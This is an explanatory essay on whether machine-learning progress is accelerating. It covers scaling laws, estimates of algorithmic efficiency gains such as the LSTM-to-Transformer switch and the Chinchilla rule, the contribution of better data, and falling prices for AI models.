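# Scalable algorithms, commercial demand and the pace of machine-learning progress

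## What does the claim say, and how can it be tested?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer finds a rule from examples, whereas older methods needed a programmer to write the rule. Web search, speech recognition, machine translation and chatbots all depend on it. Since the early 2010s, many researchers, executives and officials have held that progress in the field is accelerating. They usually give two reasons: the methods improve with more computing power and data, and companies apply them to lucrative problems, which helps pay for more of both. This argument combines several claims, and the people who popularized it did not all make the same ones.

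### Where the claim comes from

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) came closest to stating the whole claim. Their review in *Nature*, *Deep learning*, explained neural networks, the family of methods behind most of the recent progress. They predicted many more successes for neural networks, arguing that the approach needs very little engineering by hand and so can easily use more computation and data. They thought it suitable for many domains of science, business and government, and they expected new algorithms to "only accelerate this progress". Yann LeCun held a post at Facebook and Geoffrey Hinton held one at Google, but their argument was purely technical.

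Two months later, Michael Jordan and Tom Mitchell's *Machine learning* (2015), a survey in *Science*, attributed recent progress to new algorithms and theory and to rapid growth in online data and cheap computation. In the autumn of 2016 a White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), gave a similar account. It dated the current wave of progress to about 2010 and named three factors "that built upon each other". Large datasets from business, social media, science and government provided the raw material for better learning algorithms, which relied on more powerful computers.

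The council did not list money among the three factors. It mentioned growing industrial investment in the next paragraph, as happening "simultaneously", and only much later in the report predicted that the private sector would be "the main engine of progress on AI". It wrote that the pace of progress had surprised experts, which concerns their expectations, but not that progress had been accelerating since 2010. In its cover letter, the council still judged broadly human-level machines very unlikely within 20 years.

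*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a panel of seventeen experts for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, gives commerce a larger place. The panel put the maturing of machine learning first, supported by cloud computing and web data, and then added new markets and "the economic incentives to find new products and markets". According to the overview, these incentives "stimulated research advances", but according to the chapter on research trends, they "contributed to the advent of AI-driven technology". The chapter's claim that commerce led to more products is much easier to believe, but more products would not by themselves speed up progress in machine learning.

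The Stanford text uses the phrase "ever-accelerating pace" in an aside about how the lack of an agreed definition of AI may have helped the field to grow, but gives no figures to support it. In its summary, the panel calls the rate of progress "patchy and unpredictable".

### How a model learns

The training procedure helps explain the remark about engineering by hand. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines several numbers into one and passes the result to the next layer. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how much each input counts. In LeCun and colleagues' example, researchers who want to sort photographs into houses, cars, people and pets collect a large set of photographs and label each one. The network turns a photograph into one score per category, and a formula measures the error, which is the distance between those scores and the right answer.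 The training program then calculates how much the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. The researchers then test the network on photographs from outside the training set, because it needs to work on new cases.

Almost nothing in this cycle is specific to photographs. For decades engineers had to design by hand the features an image program should look for, and speech or text needed different features. A neural network learns its features from the data. A team that has ten times the data, or wants a network ten times the size, can run much the same cycle for longer on more machines. This takes more training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP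 (floating-point operations).

The models behind today's chatbots learn in stages. The first and usually the largest is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict text or other data, producing a base model. Researchers grade a base model by its loss, or log-perplexity, which is its average prediction error on text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. At one in two, the loss would be about 0.69, so lower is better.

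Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts it towards answers that score well. Google DeepMind used a comparable sequence to train AlphaGo, the program that beat a human Go champion in 2016. According to the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the developers started AlphaGo on a database of expert play and then refined it through many games against itself.

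Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with known answers. Arguments about the pace of progress are mostly about the benchmark results of frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

### Four claims in one

With these terms the argument comes apart into four propositions.

1. The methods improve with scale: the same kind of algorithm gives better results with more training compute and more data.
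2. The methods spread, because one that works on a given problem will work on many others with little new engineering.
3. Commercial money pays for the progress and steers it towards abilities that customers will buy.
4. The pace of the gains is rising.

The parts of the claim need different evidence. To test whether methods improve with scale, researchers can train the same kind of model at several sizes and see whether the loss falls in a regular way. The formulas they fit to these results are called scaling laws. To test whether the methods spread across fields, researchers have to compare how much special work each new application took. The effect of money is harder to establish, because researchers must guess what would have happened without it and because investors also follow results that others have already produced. Testing whether the pace of progress is rising requires a measure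 of ability that stays comparable over many years.

Backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a neural network affects its error, dates from the 1970s and 1980s. Most machine-learning researchers had nevertheless given up on neural networks by the late 1990s. LeCun and colleagues dated the revival to about 2006, with an early boost from graphics chips that let researchers train networks 10 or 20 times faster. Neural networks could presumably have improved with scale all along, but researchers lacked the hardware and data to show it.

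Machine learning also spread, and made a lot of money, without large models. The blog post *Machine learning futures 2* (2016) describes a "quiet revolution" that began at Google in about 2003, when companies built machine learning into their online services. They kept the models simple so that they would run fast, and improved the predictions by collecting more data about their users. The data grew but the networks did not, so "scale" can mean more than one thing. Funders have also withdrawn from the field. In the mid-1980s, after AI had failed to produce significant practical successes, interest fell and the money dried up, in what historians of the field call the "AI winter".

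The Stanford panel accepted that large datasets and computing power had driven progress and that markets had helped, but it did not accept that progress spread easily to new applications. It wrote that each application "typically requires years of specialized research". These views are consistent, whether or not the last one still holds.

Even if models improve with scale, the pace of improvement need not rise. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If a company multiplied its resources by ten every two years, its models would improve by the same amount every two years. Altman's case for continued investment also depends on the premise that the social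 and economic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential". On this view, value accelerates while intelligence grows at a constant pace, so two people who disagree about whether "AI" is accelerating could both be right if one means its value and the other means its intelligence.

### What counts as acceleration

A useful definition of acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress on a stated scale. For an exponential trend, that means a shorter doubling time. The everyday sense, growth by larger and larger amounts, is too broad because it fits every exponential trend, including one whose doubling time has not changed in fifty years. The table follows three imaginary quantities that start at 10.

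| Month | Adds 10 every 7 months | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles ever sooner | Average doubling time of the last quantity since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 7 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7.0 months |
| 14 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 5.3 months |
| 21 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 4.2 months |
| 28 | 50 | 160 | 640 | 3.5 months |

The quantity that doubles every seven months gains 10, 20, 40 and then 80 over successive seven-month periods. Its growth rate stays at about 10% a month, so only the quantity with the shrinking doubling time accelerates in the narrower sense. The three are indistinguishable at month 7, and at month 14 measurement error could easily hide the gap between 40 and 50, which is one reason disputes about recent trends take so long to settle.

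If *y* is the quantity and *y*′ its rate of change, progress is *y*′ on a linear scale and *y*′/*y* on a logarithmic scale. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by *y*′/*y*. For an exponential trend, *y*′ keeps rising while *y*′/*y* stays constant.

Whether progress appears to speed up or slow down can depend on the scale used to measure it. The National Science and Technology Council illustrated the speed of progress with ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs identify what is in a photograph. The best error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. If it had fallen by the same number of percentage points each year, through roughly 20, 15 and 9%, a linear chart would show steady progress. But the share of remaining errors eliminated each year would have risen from 22% to 62%, so a logarithmic chart would show strong acceleration. If researchers had instead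 eliminated the same share each year, about 39%, the logarithmic chart would be a straight line, but the yearly gain would have shrunk from ten percentage points to two, so the linear chart would show progress slowing.

The same problem affects the two measures that people now cite most often. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. The time horizon, from the evaluator METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% success. The ECI plots as a nearly straight line, while the time horizon curves upwards. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that the two plots are essentially the same, with the vertical axis transformed. On METR's tasks, the time horizon doubles with about every additional 6% of tasks solved, so steady gains in the score correspond to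 exponential gains in hours.

Lewis's best example is a pair of successive models from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If minutes are the right unit of ability, that single update, a gain of 426 minutes, was a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the gain was about 1.3, whereas the climb from a one-minute horizon to 293 minutes took more than eight. Doublings seem a far more sensible measure. Lewis also offered a reason to prefer them, which is that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for that person. Minutes still have some merit, since employers pay for work by the hour, and an agent that can take on tasks twice as long may be worth roughly twice as much.

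Lewis concluded that no existing measure has units that represent equal amounts of ability. Lizka Vaintrob had made a similar point in the February 2026 essay *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, arguing that looking for speed-ups in benchmark scores reveals nothing real unless the scores have natural units, which most lack.

This goes a little too far, because a sudden speed-up does survive a change of scale. Let *f*(*y*) be the same score on some other smooth scale. Its rate of change is *f*′(*y*) × *y*′. If progress suddenly speeds up on a certain date, *f*′(*y*) is the same just before and just after, so the rate rises by the same factor on both scales. Changing the scale can flatten a gentle curve, but it can't remove a sharp break unless the new scale has a break in the same place.

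Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for both gentle curves and sharp breaks. The analysts fitted eight trends, from a straight line to curves that steepen over time, to each of four measures and checked which best predicted later results that they had left out of the fit. They took the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting, so a straight line means exponential growth and an exponential curve means double-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking.

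Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the ECI became 90% faster after a break in April 2024, and growth in the time horizon became 40% faster after a break in October 2024. If both measures tracked the same quantity on smooth scales, the dates and speed-ups should match. They match only loosely, which may be noise from a small number of models or a sign that the measures track somewhat different abilities. Lewis suspects a problem with the scales themselves. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, at about the same time as the models that are particularly good at such tasks, so the scales may have changed just when the trend seemed to.

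## What makes a learning algorithm scale?

A learning algorithm scales if extra training compute keeps lowering its loss, at a rate that researchers can predict from smaller runs. For language models the results usually fit a power law:

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

*C* is training compute in FLOP. *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable even for a perfect model. The constant *a* scales the loss above *E*, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly that loss falls as compute increases.

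The exponents for language models are small. If *α* is 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, which removes about 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes about 11% of what remains.

| Compute | Loss above the floor | Fall since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |
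| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 |

To halve the loss above the floor, a developer would need 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, which is about a million times the compute.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, with *α* at 0.05, the loss above the floor would shrink by 7.7% each year. The absolute reduction would therefore get smaller every year, even as compute kept multiplying by five. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) argues that without continuing gains in the efficiency of hardware and algorithms, advanced performance could take millennia of training or impossibly many chips.

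In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the loss of OpenAI's base models, which fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fixed algorithm on steadily growing compute could not produce that acceleration. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for a chart of the same losses against training FLOP.

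Small falls in loss can matter a good deal. The loss is an average per token (a word or fragment of a word), and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the average loss falls by 0.1, the probability that the model gives a 50-token passage rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Jared Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, though loss doesn't capture whatever reinforcement learning adds later.

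### Gains that grow with compute

Researchers compare two algorithms by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the better one cuts the compute needed for a given performance. A gain of 3 means the better algorithm needs a third of the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute: if the older algorithm needs compute *C* to reach some loss and the newer one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*).

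Most earlier work treated the gain as a single number. That is correct if the new algorithm changes only the constant *a*, because the two loss curves then run parallel on logarithmic axes. But suppose that the new algorithm also has a steeper exponent, *α*′. The floor is the same for both, since it belongs to the data, so equal loss means:

*a* × *C*^(−*α*) = *a*′ × (*C*/*f*)^(−*α*′)

Solving for *f* gives:

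*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*a*′)^(1/*α*′) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*α*′)

The gain now grows with compute, which makes the improvement scale-dependent. If the exponents are 0.05 and 0.06, the gain grows as *C*^(1/6), where *C* is the compute that the older algorithm would need, and a thousandfold rise in *C* multiplies the gain by about 3.2. If *C* is instead the compute spent on the newer model, the power becomes *α*′/*α* − 1, and the same rise multiplies the gain by about 4.

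Such an improvement is easy to miss in a small test. A steeper curve can start out higher, and then the better algorithm does worse than the old one until the runs get large enough. The reverse also happens. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

### Tracing a 22,000-fold gain

Early measurements of algorithmic progress tracked the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown re-implemented well-known image-recognition networks and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. By 2019 the compute required had fallen 44-fold.

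In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and estimated that algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They had no direct measure of algorithmic quality, so they credited algorithms with the improvement that growth in model size and data could not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to how economists estimate technological progress, as the growth left over after counting the inputs.

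An estimate calculated as a leftover is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good algorithms and data at any one date, which is untrue. In 2025 Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

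Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They began with ablations, which involve swapping out one component of a working system and measuring how much worse it performs. They used a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models (parameters are a model's adjustable weights). For each variant, they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

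The individual gains were modest. A newer activation function, the rule that a unit applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding token order saved a factor of 1.44, and a better optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, saved a factor of 1.67. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range. The schedule for update size made less than a 5% difference.

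The combined gain was also smaller than researchers would usually predict by multiplying the individual gains. For four changes made to Transformers since 2017, multiplying the estimates predicts a gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The parts don't fit, so the car would run worse than the original Model T did, and an engineer who judged engines that way would overrate the new one.

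Moving from the older standard design to a modern Transformer gave a total gain of 7.9-fold at this small scale. Adding generous published estimates for better data, better tokenization and one more architectural change raised the gain to 76-fold, which still left a factor of 290 unaccounted for.

The older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can compare each token directly with the earlier ones in its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes on the same web text, set the loss floor at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the loss above it. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer.

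With those exponents, ten times the compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's loss above the floor and 19% of the Transformer's, so the gap widens as the models grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The extrapolated ratio for the largest training runs of 2017 is about 77, close to the 60 that Ho and colleagues had estimated from historical models.

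Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" Transformer without the four later changes. Its exponent was 0.089, and they treat the difference from 0.093 as negligible. But over the millionfold range between their experiments and the 2023 frontier, this small difference would nearly double the gain from those changes, so calling the changes "scale-invariant" is a slight simplification.

Their other scale-dependent improvement is a better way to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data, rather than a new architecture. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP for *N* parameters and *D* tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a bigger model only by using less data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model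 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times the data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They trained a model called Chinchilla this way, and researchers have used its name for the rule ever since.

The cost of the Kaplan rule follows from the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

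The last two terms are the losses from having too small a model and too little data. Under the Kaplan rule, data grows as *C*^0.27, so the data term shrinks only as *C*^(−0.076). With balanced growth, both terms shrink as *C*^(−0.154). Once the data term dominates, the Kaplan rule therefore roughly halves the exponent. By the formula for *f* above, the gain from correcting the rule then grows roughly as the square root of compute.

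The correction is only a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP. It reaches 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level that Gundlach and colleagues use, and about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula. Its small size at lower compute may explain why the mistake lasted two years. Steven Byrnes (2026) suggested in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and that exposing it took a batch of expensive runs.

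Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated the whole set of improvements to 2023.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer under the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The LSTM-to-Transformer switch and the Chinchilla correction together account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. But that reconstructed gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain, and the two changes account for about 72% of the full gain. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

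### Small models and long extrapolations

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. The 2023 total is for runs with at least ten thousand times as much compute, so nearly all of it is extrapolated from two fitted lines. Small errors in the lines' slopes grow quickly over that distance.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in each direction, a shift of less than 0.007. When they kept the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed only the exponents, it ranged from 17 to more than 2 million, though that version also misstates the losses they had measured. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total.

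An earlier version of the paper gave a gain of 6,930 for the same period, about twice the current figure.

Ho replied in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho largely accepted the argument about scale, even though it undercut the usual reading of the 22,000-fold estimate, but objected to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". An effect that depends on scale might itself change with scale, and nobody has checked it at larger sizes. (That version of the paper extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, and the current one stops about a factor of eight lower.)

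The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune Transformers at every size, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They searched for good learning rates in the same way for both designs, but they concede that better settings might narrow the gap. Tuning has narrowed a similar gap before. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple optimizer, was inherently worse for Transformers, until a 2025 study showed that it worked nearly as well with the right settings.

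Comparisons of exponents between studies are almost worthless. Hoffmann and colleagues' Transformers had an exponent of 0.154, against 0.093 here, but were trained with a different tokenizer and on different text. That difference is more than twice the gap between the Transformer and the LSTM. A fair comparison needs the same data throughout, as Gundlach and colleagues had. A 2021 study of speech models also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs, but several other studies have found that architecture barely affects the exponent.

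Some evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understated the effect. They assigned a constant gain of 2 to the mixture of experts, a design that splits a network into many parts and uses only a few for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies of this design in which the gain keeps rising with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Replacing the 2 with 7 would raise the 2023 total to nearly 12,000, within a factor of two of the original estimate. The disagreement between the two studies indicates how uncertain these numbers are.

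The direction of the result therefore looks much more certain than its size. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM widened within the range tested, and the Chinchilla correction becomes more valuable with scale for reasons that are easy to work out on paper. No one knows whether the total is 3,000 or 30,000.

### Progress compared with what?

Scale-dependence makes it hard to measure how fast algorithms are improving. Byrnes imagines that developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as the models grew, an analyst using Ho and colleagues' method would record a further tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or about 39% a year, even though nobody had improved an algorithm since the switch.

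Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Nobody would train a large LSTM today, so a growing advantage over LSTMs is a poor measure of what this year's research has added. To measure that, an analyst would have to run last year's methods at this year's scale, which few people outside the leading companies could afford.

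Forecasters also risk counting compute twice. They often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If the efficiency gain itself grows as some power of compute, a company that buys chips faster will also appear to improve its algorithms faster, and forecasters could mistake an acceleration in spending for one in algorithms.

Forethought used the earlier version of the paper to compare the gain up to 2025 with the gain from the same algorithms if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold with growing compute, doubling about every 7 months, but would have risen only 155-fold with fixed compute, doubling about every 13 months. Even the 155-fold gain came almost entirely from the switch to Transformers. In the current version of the paper, total progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP is perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's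 law would bring over ten years. Small developers have therefore gained far less from a decade of research than large ones.

Research might not have been that slow if compute had stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* agrees that a single multiplier is the wrong model, but offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning larger runs. If they had been stuck at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would presumably have searched harder for whatever works best at that scale. The historical record can't settle this, which makes it harder to work out whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more chips.

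### Better data and larger runs

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so their experiments could not measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that much of the measured progress comes from such improvements. Meta's Llama 2 was trained on mostly random web pages with little filtering. Alibaba's later Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, all meant to raise its benchmark scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still outperform Qwen3 on obscure internet forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark covers.

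Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They could not compare losses fairly across different training texts, so they compared scores on ten relatively easy benchmarks, which made the results noisier. Over the period, better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

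These results fit those of Gundlach and colleagues better than the title suggests. The 2019 recipe already used a Transformer, so the big change in architecture came before the period studied. Both teams found only modest gains from later changes to models. Byrnes, who claims no expertise, similarly guessed a gain of less than tenfold since 2018.

Byrnes checked that guess against nanochat, a small open model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes attributes 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 8-fold to better data, 5-fold to better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold to tuning the software to the chips. The split is guesswork, but it shows that much smaller gains in several areas can multiply into a very large one.

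Data improvements may also depend on scale, with smaller benefits for larger models. Patel and Han think small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste. A large model can absorb mediocre text along with the good, and strict filtering leaves so little text that the model has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. If that holds at the frontier, the 12-fold gain from data overstates what the largest developers got from filtering.

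Patel and Han also doubt that compute savings are the right way to judge model research. In a very large run, the updates can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and the chips can spend too long waiting for one another. Much architecture research has gone into removing these obstacles. A change that saves no FLOP in a small test may allow a run a thousand times larger to finish. The ability to complete such runs is surely a large part of what makes an algorithm scale in the everyday sense, and compute-equivalent gains measured on small models cannot capture it.

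Leading developers have also moved away from the Chinchilla rule. The rule minimizes the cost of training, but a company with many customers also has to pay to run the model, and smaller models are cheaper to run. According to Patel and Han, frontier developers now train on up to 100 times more data than the rule recommends for a given model size.

Recent estimates of the overall pace still range widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats a 2024 study's estimate of two- to sixfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), on which Ho also worked, uses benchmark scores, and its main method gives about sixfold a year. That method assumes that progress shifts the line relating capability to compute without making it steeper, which is questioned in the appendix but left to future work. *Two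 AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a study of whether small developers can catch up, also uses a single rate for simplicity.

Ho's own best guess is that methods become about ten times more efficient each year when training after the pretraining stage is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. But Ho finds this number suspicious. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make the later model's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs don't look that different. Ho thinks that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both contribute, and that data better explains the most recent gains, because capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

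Reinforcement learning is the largest gap in this evidence, because nobody has yet published a curve for it like the ones for the LSTM and the Transformer. In the Epoch AI post, Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which learned through reinforcement learning to write out long working before answering, gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. This kind of training seems to depend on scale. A model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and Forethought notes that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

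## How far have scalable methods spread since 2012?

In 2016 the Stanford panel wrote that each new application of AI typically took years of specialized research, but Google's experience with deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) already looked different. *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016) reports that the company had two deep-learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 four years later, which works out to a doubling about every five months. The count came from a company spokesperson, and a "project" could be anything from an experiment to a feature in Gmail, but the projects covered all of Google's major products, including search, Android, translation, maps, YouTube and self-driving cars.

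### One method, retrained for each task

Speech recognition came first. In 2009 a group at Microsoft invited Geoffrey Hinton to visit and then tried neural networks on speech. Their first prototypes improved accuracy by more than 30%, one of the company's research heads told Parloff. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft published a similar result, cutting the share of words their system got wrong on recorded telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Microsoft put the technique into its commercial speech products that year, and Google followed in August 2012.

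The breakthrough in image recognition came in October 2012, when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. A program could offer five labels for each photograph and failed if none was right. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the photographs and the runner-up on 26.2%, so AlexNet made 42% fewer errors. Parloff describes this less exactly as "almost twice the accuracy".

Scalable methods took longer to spread to translation. In late 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-by-phrase translation system with a neural network that processed whole sentences. Google's researchers reported that human judges found 60% fewer translation errors on average, but the test used simple, isolated sentences, which probably overstated the improvement.

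Comparable figures are harder to find for search, recommendation and advertising. Companies already used simpler machine learning for all three, and they judged new models by clicks, viewing time or revenue on their own services. Google added a neural network called RankBrain to its search engine in 2015, and in 2016 its engineers described the networks that chose YouTube's recommendations, but outsiders had no error rate they could check for either system.

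These systems shared a training procedure, but a network that recognized dogs could not transcribe speech. For each task, a team had to collect examples with correct answers, choose a suitable design, train the network and keep it working as conditions changed. Free software such as Google's TensorFlow and rented graphics chips made training cheaper. The labelled examples were the main expense, and ImageNet alone had more than 14 million of them. According to Parloff, most commercial applications therefore came from companies with vast stores of data, such as Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Baidu and Amazon. Researchers hoped to train networks on unlabelled data instead, but in 2016 Parloff still called that problem "uncracked".

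### One model for many tasks

Pretraining largely solved the problem of labelling data for language. A model can learn by predicting missing or upcoming words, and the text itself supplies the correct answers, so nobody needs to label anything. In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model and Google's BERT both used this approach with the Transformer, a design that also gained more from extra compute than its predecessors had. Google's researchers pretrained BERT once, then added a single layer for each new task and trained the model briefly on labelled examples. BERT got the best results to date on eleven language tasks. With GPT-3, in 2020, users could often skip the extra training and simply describe the task in words, perhaps with a few examples.

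This changed the economics of each application. Suppose that a separate system for each task costs *L*, while a shared model costs *P* to pretrain and *a* to adapt to each task. For *n* tasks, the totals are:

separate systems = *n* × *L*

shared model = *P* + *n* × *a*

If *L* is $500,000, *P* is $100 million and *a* is $5,000, all invented figures, the shared model becomes cheaper after about 200 tasks. At 10,000 tasks it costs $15,000 per task, about a thirty-third of the price of a separate system. A business that wants another application pays a little towards the pretraining each time it uses the model, rather than paying up front, so it can try an idea that would never have justified a research team. It still has to pay for its own testing and integration, which may cost a hospital or a bank much more than $5,000.

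The price of using the models has fallen too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

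The 13-fold figure is an average. The price of a given level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when that level is new, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Prices also fall faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold) than in games (7- to 10-fold). According to the summary, prices have fallen this fast for five years, but the detailed measurements in the full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), start in 2023, and the evidence for earlier years is coarser.

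Using an index of 21,024 posted prices, Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Roodman and Bye's 13-fold fall is equivalent to 92% a year. The estimates differ mostly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can still do a fixed job, while Zhu estimates how posted prices relate to capability across the whole market, where most models are not the cheapest for their level. The average posted price rose slightly in Zhu's period, so buyers gained entirely from better models. Half of the decline in the adjusted price came in February and September 2025, when cheap and capable new models entered the market, and there was no decline from January to July 2026.

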